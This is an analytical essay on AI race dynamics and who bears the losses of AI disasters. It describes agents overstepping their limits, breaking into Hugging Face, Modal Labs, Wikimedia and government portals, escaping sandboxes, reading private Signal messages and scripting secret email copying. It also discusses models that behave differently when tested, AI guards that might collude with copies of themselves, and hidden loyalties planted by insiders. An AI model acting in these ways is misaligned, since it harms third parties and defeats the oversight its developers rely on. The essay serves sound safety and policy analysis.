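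The process might not run to the end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a related scenario by Kasirzadeh, argues that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. Mass unemployment or a political revolt might interrupt that progress. If AI development stopped halfway, the losses could remain unequal, with many workers already poorer and the owners of AI companies still rich.

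### An AI that obeys the winner

An AI system that does what its owner wants can still be catastrophic for everybody else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this misuse of aligned AI separately from takeover by misaligned AI, and a good reason to do so is that the losses fall on different people. If the winner of the race used an obedient system to dominate the world, the people controlling it would gain and their rivals would lose. Third parties, who never competed, would be at the winner's mercy.

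Most of the winning country's own citizens might lose as well. Katzke and Futerman argue that an advantage large enough to defeat foreign armies would also work at home. The few people in control of the system might be the heads of one company, the leader of a government project, or part of the national security establishment. Their decisive advantage over the rest of the country would make a successful coup far more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite Davidson and colleagues (2025) on how a small group might use AI to take over.

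Katzke and Futerman suggest that AI should sometimes refuse its operators, as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Such a system would put the law or a constitution ahead of its immediate owner's orders. They doubt that a state could work out the necessary rules during a race, when development would be hurried and secret.

An AI has a hidden loyalty if someone has secretly trained it to serve a particular person or group while it appears to serve its official owner. If a senior engineer at the leading company trained its AI this way, the AI would obey the engineer but be misaligned with the company, its customers and its government. If the engineer then used it to seize power, the company would lose along with its competitors, and only the engineer and a few allies would gain. If the secret training went wrong, the engineer would lose too.

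Arguments that the maker would share everyone else's fate usually treat the maker as a single actor. This makes no difference if everyone dies, but when a few insiders can gain from a disaster for their own company or country, it hides the most important division, which is between those insiders and the rest of that company or country.

Better alignment may change who is at risk as well as how great the risk is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if developers learn to make AI obey, this may reduce the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI but increase the risk that people use AI to dominate others.

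### What common fate implies for the decision to race

People who support racing often compare a shared disaster with domination by a rival. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, they will build superintelligence, because 10 per cent is less than 20.

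The result changes if extinction is sufficiently worse than domination. If China would also run a 10 per cent risk of losing control, holding back brings an 18 per cent chance of domination and a 2 per cent chance of extinction, while building brings a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Leaving aside any gains from success, holding back is the better choice once extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as domination. The physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, thought during the Second World War that even Nazi rule would be preferable to a risk of ending humanity.

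Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is not in even the likely winner's interest. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and lower two of its payoffs. The payoff for mutual racing falls from 2 to 1 because of the risks of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because a lead may not bring dominance. The table shows one actor's payoffs after both changes. The numbers only rank the outcomes by preference.

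| | Rival does not race | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Actor does not race | 3 | 0 |
| Actor races | 3 | 1 |

Racing no longer gives an advantage over a rival that holds back. But with these payoffs it is never worse than restraint and is better if the rival races, so an actor with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument supports a lower payoff for racing alone, since a lone racer can also lose control. If that payoff fell to 2, restraint would be the better response to a rival that holds back, and the game would become a stag hunt. They leave open whether an actor should race against a rival that is certain to race, because extinction may be much worse than the rival's dominance. They think that no rival is certain to race and that deterrence or cooperation can make a rival less likely to race.

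Rivals who would share the same fate also have a reason to help each other with safety. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state gains if another loses control of superintelligence, so each should want to share methods that prevent this. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use nuclear weapons without authorisation. This reasoning is weaker for small accidents, since a company may be content to see a competitor's product fail.

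### Who would bear each kind of loss

The table runs roughly from the least to the most severe outcome. "Argument alone" means that no AI system has yet caused anything comparable.

| Outcome | Who would bear the loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Contained incident | Mostly the business that deployed the system, and sometimes a third party | Real cases |
| Regional or sectoral disaster | People and firms that rely on the affected services; the maker if it uses the system itself or has to pay for the damage | Argument alone |
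| Domination through an obedient AI | Rivals, third parties and probably most of the winner's citizens, while those in control gain | Argument alone |
| Seizure of power through a hidden loyalty | Almost everyone, including the company that built the system, while a few insiders gain | Argument alone |
| Global disaster with survivors | People in every country, perhaps very unequally | Argument alone |
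| Gradual and permanent loss of influence | Workers and ordinary citizens first, owners and officials later | Argument, with limited support from the history of rentier states |
| Takeover by misaligned AI that leaves survivors | All survivors lose power, including the maker; deaths could be uneven | Argument alone |
| Extinction | Everyone | Equal by definition; that AI would cause it is argument alone |

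## Whether a leading developer can protect itself

Extinction would kill everyone, including the leading developer, but the leader might fare better than its rivals in a lesser disaster. Developers and governments have several ideas for reducing the risk, from slowing down near the end of the race to building shelters. Some of these would make a disaster less likely, which protects rivals as much as the leader. Others would reduce only the leader's exposure, and under Tan's payoffs a leader with less to lose than its rival deploys sooner.

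### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) makes the best-known case for seeking safety through a lead. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems ever faster and people struggle to keep control of them. He argues that a country with a comfortable lead could then "cash in" part of it, for example by pausing for six months or moving much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. He thinks a country only two months ahead would not dare to do either.

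A leading developer can lower the chance of disaster by using its lead for more testing. This doesn't reduce its own losses if disaster happens anyway, because a system that fails after six more months of testing does as much damage as one that fails earlier.

Tan's learning formula gives a rough estimate of how much extra time might help. Suppose a developer has done two years of safety research and its system now has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If research remains as effective, the chance of disaster falls as follows.

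| Extra research before deployment | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 2 months | 17.5% |
| 4 months | 15.3% |
| 7 months | 12.5% |
| 2 years | 4% |

Real research may not progress as smoothly as the formula implies. Seven months of research could produce nothing, or a method that solves the problem. But the table supports Aschenbrenner's view that a two-year lead is very different from a two-month lead.

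A leader also has to be willing to use its lead for safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it does so automatically, because its level of safety equals its lead divided by enmity. Tan expects a leader to do so if it can verify that its rival is far from deployment. Rendall and colleagues are less confident about the actual leader, because the Trump administration has said it intends to pursue "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

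### How long the lead is

The available measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Because Chinese firms make many of the strongest open-weight models, the gap between the two is also a rough guide to the American lead over China.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its previous estimate was three months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months on hacking and other cyber tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the cyber gap at six to seven months.

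The true gap may be larger. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, on 41 vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model did better than earlier open-weight models but could not manage the hardest levels of the exercise. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by a factor of almost two, so a four-month lead might be closer to eight months.

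But the rival that matters to the leader is the nearest one, which may be another American company with a closed model. If that model beats the open-weight ones, the leader's lead over it is shorter than its lead over them. Unreleased systems could make the real lead longer or shorter, because either the leader or its rival may have something much stronger in its laboratory. None of these figures is close to two years. If the learning formula is roughly right, a developer that used up a lead of four to seven months would remove between a quarter and two-fifths of the danger.

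### Theft, and rivals that keep going

Theft can quickly erase a developer's lead. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal the main ideas behind AGI, or the trained system itself. With a copy of a system that does AI research, China could start its own intelligence explosion and, if it took fewer precautions, overtake the original developer. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

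A leader that holds back a finished system for more testing gives thieves more time to steal it. If the chance of theft were 5 per cent a month, the risk over a six-month delay would be 26 per cent. A thief would also acquire any faults in the system, probably without the developer's records of them.

Even if nobody steals the system, a follower may race while the leader is being careful, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". In their model, the leader's caution does some good. When the gap between the states is large, the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent if both race but only about 5 per cent if the leader pauses, because the leader still wins most of the time.

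That result depends on the loser giving up. In the earlier example of two systems that each have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 36 per cent if both developers eventually deploy. The leader can reduce this to about 32 per cent by spending four more months on safety, or to 23 per cent by spending two more years. Even a leader with a perfectly safe system would face the 20 per cent risk from its rival.

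To remove that risk, the leader would have to stop the follower. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to impose safety rules on the rest of the world, as it did with nuclear technology by offering help with peaceful uses to countries that promised not to build weapons. He considers a treaty between equals fanciful because either side could gain too much by breaking it.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work. It assumes that China would not attack while the United States was building superintelligence, and that the United States could afterwards either intimidate the Chinese government or overthrow it without unacceptable losses. A long lead therefore gives a careful leader some protection from its own mistakes, but to protect itself from other people's mistakes it would need more control over them than any country has today.

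### Winning because one's own system is safer

Some developers argue that they should win because they are more careful than their rivals. Tan adds this belief to his model by giving the two systems different chances of being safe, π_self and π_rival. In a winner-takes-all race, a player with this belief expects:

Deploying first: π_self V − (1 − π_self)D − I

Coming second: −(1 − π_rival)D

As before, V is the value of AGI, D is the loss to each player in a disaster, and I is the cost of deploying. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the advantage of going first:

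π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

The last term is the saviour premium, the expected loss that the player thinks it prevents by going first.

Suppose D is 100, and a player believes its own system has an 85 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80 per cent chance. The premium is 100 × 0.05, or 5. If AGI is worth 10 and costs 1 to deploy, the player expects −7.5 from going first and −20 from coming second. Of the 12.5 difference, 7.5 comes from the prize and 5 from the premium. If D is 1,000, the premium is 50, far more than the 7.5 from the prize.

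If the belief is true, the player's victory lowers the chance of disaster from 20 to 15 per cent for everyone, including the loser. Winning does not change how exposed the player is if a disaster happens.

A problem arises when each developer believes its own system is safer, because at most one can be right. Suppose each gives its own system an 85 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 80 per cent, a premium of 5 percentage points, when the true chance is 80 per cent for both. Both rush to deploy, each expecting a payoff of −7.5 from going first. The one that succeeds actually faces an expected payoff of −13, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent whoever wins.

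Haste can also erase a developer's safety advantage. Under Tan's learning formula, a developer that would have reached 85 per cent safety reaches only 80 per cent if it cuts its research time by about 15 per cent. A careful company that skips the last two months of a 13-month programme to beat a careless one therefore makes nobody safer.

These beliefs make restraint harder even when both players could wait. If each thinks both systems are 85 per cent safe, waiting is better when the chance that the rival will wait exceeds 33 per cent. If each thinks its rival's system is only 80 per cent safe, that threshold rises to 45 per cent. A larger disaster lowers both thresholds, to about 3 and 17 per cent when D is 1,000, because the players avoid the whole loss if both wait. Fear of disaster therefore speeds up a player that is certain its rival will deploy, but it can still hold back a player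 that thinks its rival might wait.

Tan finds this kind of reasoning among the heads of AI companies. By his account, Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, Elon Musk founded xAI to correct the faults he saw in OpenAI's and Google's systems, and Sam Altman presents American-led AGI as a safeguard against an authoritarian alternative. Tan links this pattern to the "unilateralist's curse", in which any one of several actors can take a step alone, so the most optimistic one decides for all of them.

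Any of these companies could be right about itself, but each is judging its own work, and nobody can measure a frontier system's chance of being safe to within five percentage points. A developer that does have a safer method could also share it with its rival. In the example, raising the rival system's chance of being safe from 80 to 85 per cent cuts the developer's expected loss if it comes second from 20 to 15, and the saviour premium disappears.

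### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also use its AI to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker exploits them. In 2026 two companies gave defenders time to do this by restricting access to systems with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely but made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests. In September, Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

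Restricted access lowers exposure more than it lowers the chance that an AI system will go wrong. The partners with access benefit first, because they can repair their own systems while few attackers have comparable tools. If they maintain widely used software, their repairs also protect people outside the arrangement. A hospital that runs old equipment, or a small country with no firm among the partners, benefits less.

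The head start is also short. Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said in June 2026 that open-weight models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that such models could therefore soon match Mythos on cyber tasks. Once somebody has downloaded a model, its developer can no longer control who uses it, and users can easily get round its safeguards. Kimi K3 helped the British and American testers develop attacks without refusing. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that the narrowing gap leaves defenders less time to prepare. Five months may be long enough for a software company to repair its products, but perhaps not for a power company with control equipment from the 1990s.

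These defenses are meant for attacks by people, or by AI systems that other people have built. They help much less against a disaster caused by the leader's own system. For example, an AI guard that normally stops nine attacks out of ten may stop none if the attacker is another copy of the same model with the same unintended aim, and it might even cooperate with the attacker.

A developer would test its guard before relying on it. But Rendall and colleagues, citing OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, note that leading systems can often detect testing and sometimes behave differently as a result. Good test results are therefore weak evidence of how a guard will behave in a real emergency.

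A misaligned guard could leave the organisations it protects worse off, because a defensive system needs deep access to the networks it watches. The selected partners would have given that access first. A developer could reduce this danger by using an older model as the guard, or one that another company trained separately. Such a model is less likely to share the flaw, but it may be too weak to detect what a more capable system is doing.

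Some writers hope to steer AI research more broadly towards technologies that help defenders. Rendall and colleagues think more study is needed before anyone can say whether this would work against superintelligence.

### Stopping rivals by threat or sabotage

The protections above don't interfere with a rival's project, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a world in which states threaten each other's projects directly. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival approaching dominance through AI would disable the rival's project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to build superintelligence alone.

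If each side's threat to attack the other's project worked, disaster would be less likely because nobody would deploy the dangerous system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that such a threat would slow both sides down, whereas in a race each side tries to slow only the other. Rivals have most reason to attack the leader's project, so the leader gains safety from their projects only by giving up its own attempt to win.

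Tan's cancellation effect does not apply to sabotage, because sabotaging the leader may prevent any deployment, whereas deploying first replaces one dangerous system with another. Suppose the leader's system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which the follower loses 100, and an attack has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the system permanently. The attack reduces the follower's expected loss by 10, before counting what it would lose from defeat. If the attack carries a 5 per cent risk of a war in which the follower also loses 100, the expected loss from war is 5 and the attack is worthwhile. At a 15 per cent risk of war, it is not. If the follower would lose 1,000 in the AI disaster, the attack reduces its expected loss by 100 and is worthwhile at either risk of war. Greater fear of a loss of control therefore makes a follower's threat of sabotage more believable and the follower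 more likely to carry it out.

Critics doubt that the sabotage would succeed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question how vulnerable a large, government-backed project would be to cyberattack. AI may also improve surveillance so much that covert sabotage becomes impossible. States could then threaten each other only with missiles, a situation Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable.

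Rendall and colleagues ask whether anyone would believe such a threat. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless from outside. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if a rival's AI was plainly improving itself very fast. The threat may therefore be least believable early on, when an attack would do the least harm, and most believable in a crisis.

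*The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong*, a post on LessWrong, argues that MAIM fails to produce an equilibrium and so invites miscalculation. The first claim is too strong, since any game with a finite number of players and choices has at least one equilibrium if players can choose at random. But an equilibrium in which states sometimes bomb each other would protect nobody. The worry about miscalculation is better founded, because states would have to guess how close a rival was to superintelligence and how much it would tolerate.

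*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. On this view, states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and policy should make those threats more stable. This is a fair answer to people who would prefer a world without such threats, but it doesn't show that the threats would work.

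Sabotage that only partly succeeds could also make a disaster more likely. An attack might corrupt a training run without stopping it, or disable a laboratory's monitoring but leave its AI running. A resulting disaster would harm both the attacking country and its target, along with everyone else.

### Bunkers and remote refuges

A shelter reduces exposure only for the people inside and doesn't change the chance of disaster. The best-known story about one in the AI industry concerns Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) attributes a remark about a bunker to him. The remark is evidence of what he may have feared, but not that a bunker would work.

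Whether a shelter would work depends on the hazard. Some hazards do not target survivors. A virus spreads through contact, so it cannot reach an island that nobody visits. Radioactive fallout decays, and a blackout ends when engineers restore the power. People with food, water and medicine can wait out such hazards if they get inside in time and their supplies last. A leading developer knows its own deployment date, so it can send people to the shelter beforehand, while its rivals may find out too late.

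An AI that regarded the survivors as a threat would be a different kind of hazard, because it could search for them. Builders, suppliers and staff know where a bunker is, and their invoices are stored on computers. A system that could read most of the world's records might therefore find a bunker that was secret enough to deter burglars. A shelter also needs air and usually some contact with the outside world, which could also expose it.

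Other hazards are permanent, so they could kill people in shelters without targeting them. In Greenblatt's scenario of unchecked industrial expansion, people in shelters survive only because the AI systems care enough to preserve them. Without that care, a private bunker with ten years of food would only delay its owners' deaths.

Even a successful shelter might protect only a company's directors or a country's cabinet, not their customers or citizens, and the prize they were racing for would probably be gone. Shelters still matter to the race because the people inside may be the ones who decide when to deploy, and a president, for example, could have much less to lose than the country does.

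### Where protection is plausible and where it fails

A leading developer can protect itself most easily in a contained incident. Backups, limits on what an agent may change and a reliable off switch will save most of what the developer could lose. These precautions cost little compared with the damage, and the developer can take them without its rivals' cooperation.

A leading developer could probably gain its greatest advantage over others in a disaster limited to one region or sector. It might have a separate power supply, software it has already repaired and staff who understand the failing system. The damage would also be temporary, and help could come from outside the region. Nobody has tested such preparations against a large AI failure, but they resemble those that hospitals and armies already make for ordinary emergencies.

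In a global disaster with survivors, the same preparations would be less useful because no unaffected region could send aid. A leader also depends on other countries in ways it can't quickly change. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips are made in Taiwan. An American company whose data centres survived a global collapse would have no new chips and few customers able to pay. Even if it lost less than its rivals, it might still lose most of what it had hoped to win.

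Once people have permanently lost control of AI, shelters and separate power supplies no longer preserve anything a leader competes for. The leader can protect itself from this outcome, or from extinction, only by preventing it. It can use its lead to work on safety, share methods that work, or get its rivals to slow down too. These measures also protect its rivals, so they give the leader no advantage in the race.

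## What the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

Contained incidents are the only outcome on the severity scale with real cases to examine, and many occurred in 2026. Most involved AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Organisations that had no part in building or testing the agents usually bore the first losses. The developers' losses came later, through delays, investigations and lawsuits.

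### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents stuck on hard tasks began looking for answers on other companies' systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents also copied private test data into a public dataset.

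Hugging Face had to respond without knowing whose agents had attacked it. Its staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company called in law enforcement and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, then said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

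Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*, reported that an agent had also compromised the account of a customer running an application at Modal Labs, a cloud computing firm. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) puts the number of hacked services at five, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI's agents also harmed the company itself. On 4 July, a week before the break-in, they overloaded and disabled an internal software service. From 13 to 19 July they attacked the company's networks again and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that OpenAI lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

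The outage on 4 July could have been a useful warning because it harmed the developer alone, but a private loss encourages caution only if the people in charge understand what caused it. OpenAI rebuilt the service by 8 July and restarted its tests, and three days later agents were inside Hugging Face. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled the outage did not grasp the significance of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs.

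The attack did not improve the agents' test scores. Many already had the answer they needed but continued the attack because they had misunderstood OpenAI's grading.

### The other victims

Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists several more cases from 2026. Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations between April and July. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of these models ran on 15 systems. In May a Google Gemini model broke into three companies. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later apologised, according to Khaleej Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026).

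The table sets out the main cases.

| Developer and date | Victim | Loss | Who found or announced it | Time until it was public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Some private data, credentials and control of servers | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI found the source | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI's role |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | A customer of Modal Labs | Control of an application | Modal Labs confirmed it | About 20 days |
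| OpenAI, June 2026 | Australian government | Unauthorised access to the Medicare portal | Australia's prime minister announced it | Less than 5 months |
| OpenAI, May 2026 or later | Wikimedia Foundation | Unauthorised test edits and possibly an outage | Wikimedia | Up to 5 months |
| OpenAI, date unknown | ChatGPT users | 53 uploaded images copied to outside websites | OpenAI announced it | Unknown |
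| Anthropic, April to July 2026 | Three organisations | Unauthorised access to their systems | Anthropic announced it | Up to 4 months |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Philadelphia police | A false report of a homicide | Anthropic announced it | About 3 months |
| Google, May 2026 | Three companies | Unauthorised access to their systems | Unknown | At least 2 months |
| Meta, 2026 | A Meta employee | Privacy of Signal messages | The employee | Unknown |
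| Unnamed developers, 2026 | Indian organisations | Confidential records and personal data | The developers | Unknown |

Google's figure is inferred. Osmonbekov (2026) reported on 6 August, in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, that Meta was the third large developer to acknowledge an incident, so Google must have disclosed its own later.

Few of these victims had anything to gain from the race. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, found that agents linked to OpenAI had made test edits, which readers never saw, and had tried and failed to hack a public note-taking tool. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) adds that the agents sent millions of automated requests, which may have caused an outage in May.

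Some victims may never learn what happened to their images. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* reports that OpenAI could not notify the owners of the 53 images because it had anonymized the images and could no longer match them to accounts. OpenAI did not make clear whether the images were private photographs of real people or AI-generated.

In the earlier case of the wiped production database, the victim had chosen to use the coding agent, unlike Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police, and could have limited what the agent was able to change. Wikimedia also bore a more ordinary cost in 2025, when bots generated 65 per cent of its most resource-intensive traffic and its bandwidth use rose by 50 per cent. Those bots may have done exactly what their operators wanted, in which case the harm to Wikimedia was an externality without any misalignment.

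More cases came to light in November. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that Muse, Meta's AI agent, read an employee's private messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Meta called such events isolated. Signal had to change its own product to block screenshots because of other companies' agents. At NewCore, a security firm, two xAI agents tried 31 times in five days to reach apps connected to staff accounts, but got no data. OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them and nobody lost anything.

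These losses are much smaller than those in the disasters that the formal models describe. The victims still had working computers, police and courts afterwards, and could repair the damage or complain about it. A global disaster might destroy all of that, so it is unsafe to assume that its losses would fall in the same proportions or that the developer would again have time to pay some of the cost later.

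### Who finds out, and who controls the evidence

Hugging Face detected its own intruders, but it may be an exception. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said in October that none of the affected Indian organisations had noticed anything, and that the AI companies had reported every case. According to The Indian Express' *Bypassing firewalls, AI agents accessed data of Indian firms*, the companies reported the cases voluntarily, and CERT-In did not name the companies or the affected organisations.

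TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity by 26 September. OpenAI was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, which it expected to take months. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered Hugging Face the worst case it had found. An organisation that has noticed nothing cannot change its passwords, tell its own customers or ask for compensation until it is warned.

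The number of known incidents depends partly on how hard each developer has looked and how much it has chosen to publish. OpenAI appears most often in the table, but this does not show that its agents are the most dangerous, because a company that never searched its records would have fewer known incidents.

Outside checks have been limited. OpenAI let two investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research work on its premises for six days in total. OpenAI could remove material from their report, though METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes. METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The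 Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says the company gave his communication with METR as the reason, although talking to METR was part of his job. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»* also reports OpenAI's account that the three broke clear rules on confidential information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns. Whichever account is right, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell investigators.

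Officials also disagree with developers about what went wrong. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, said that logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. OpenAI says its agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Both descriptions could fit the July case, because OpenAI had told its agents to attack test targets but had not told them to attack Hugging Face. The victim's loss is the same either way, but Ferguson's description makes it harder for a developer to blame the AI system.

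### What the incidents cost the developers

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that tighter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" at the company. OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible for the break-in, and at first stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It also interrupted reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training.

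| What OpenAI held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |

The 11-day pause followed a second failure in September, when a research model gained limited internet access despite the safeguards OpenAI had added over the summer. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its research environments. These agents found further ways out, which the company closed before it resumed training. Separately, Reuters reported that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably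 stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Some of the burden will outlast the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. This extra computing is an alignment tax in Tan's sense, and a rival can avoid it by not doing such monitoring.

Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

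The developers chose how long to pause training and could resume once they thought their systems were safe enough, whereas Hugging Face had no choice about its losses. But the pauses may have cost OpenAI more than the break-in cost Hugging Face, because frontier training is so expensive. If so, OpenAI bore a large part of the total loss it caused, though its lost training time did not compensate anyone.

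### Whether rivals gained

After OpenAI stopped training and had to explain itself to regulators, its closest rival, Anthropic, soon faced many of the same questions, though a competitor might have expected to benefit. On 14 October the FTC sent both companies document demands of more than 50 pages each, first reported by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

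According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), the inquiry covers the whole industry, including METR, which had helped to investigate the incidents. The FTC has not accused any of the organisations involved of breaking the law. A task force set up by President Trump has ordered every AI company to report safety incidents immediately, including those whose agents have never harmed anyone. KSAT reported that witnesses from the laboratories appeared at a New York City Council hearing on AI risk on 5 October.

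The shared FTC inquiry is limited evidence of a shared loss. The FTC might have investigated Anthropic even if OpenAI's agents had never touched Hugging Face, because Anthropic had incidents of its own, including the false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt by its agents to fill in visa applications on a State Department website. The reporting order and METR's inclusion are better evidence that one developer's failures can create work for others.

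Some consequences fell on OpenAI alone. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of the company in September, Axios reported. Eight states sued it on 14 October over alleged harm to children who used ChatGPT. By late November a dozen states were suing it, and California's complaint cited the Hugging Face break-in and asked for civil penalties. Tan's cancellation effect does not apply to a penalty on one developer, so if the courts side with the states, these lawsuits could encourage more caution than an industry-wide inquiry would.

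Anthropic's business kept growing during these months. When it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, it disclosed that more than 1,900 customers had each paid it at least $1 million over the past year, almost double the number in April. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* cites a possible valuation of between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, and reports that small investors were enthusiastic about Anthropic and gloomy about OpenAI. The growth may have begun well before July, so these figures cannot show that Anthropic won customers from OpenAI because of the break-in, but they suggest that a developer can disclose several incidents and still attract customers and investors. Anthropic also warned in the filing that the FTC inquiry could be costly and force changes to its models.

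Rivals also gained from OpenAI's repairs. The company's tests uncovered previously unknown flaws in open-source software, which it reported to the software's maintainers. One was in a widely used program, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anyone who installs the corrected versions is safer, including OpenAI's competitors.

### Whether the pauses slowed the race

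OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot". Tan predicted that a warning shot would not slow a race unless governments changed the payoffs. OpenAI's first pause seems to contradict this, since it came weeks before the FTC confirmed its inquiry on 30 September. But OpenAI may have expected regulators and courts to act, and it had other reasons to stop. Agents had taken over part of its research infrastructure, and early tests suggested that its forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI may therefore have been protecting itself when it paused to repair its laboratory, whatever it thought about a shared disaster.

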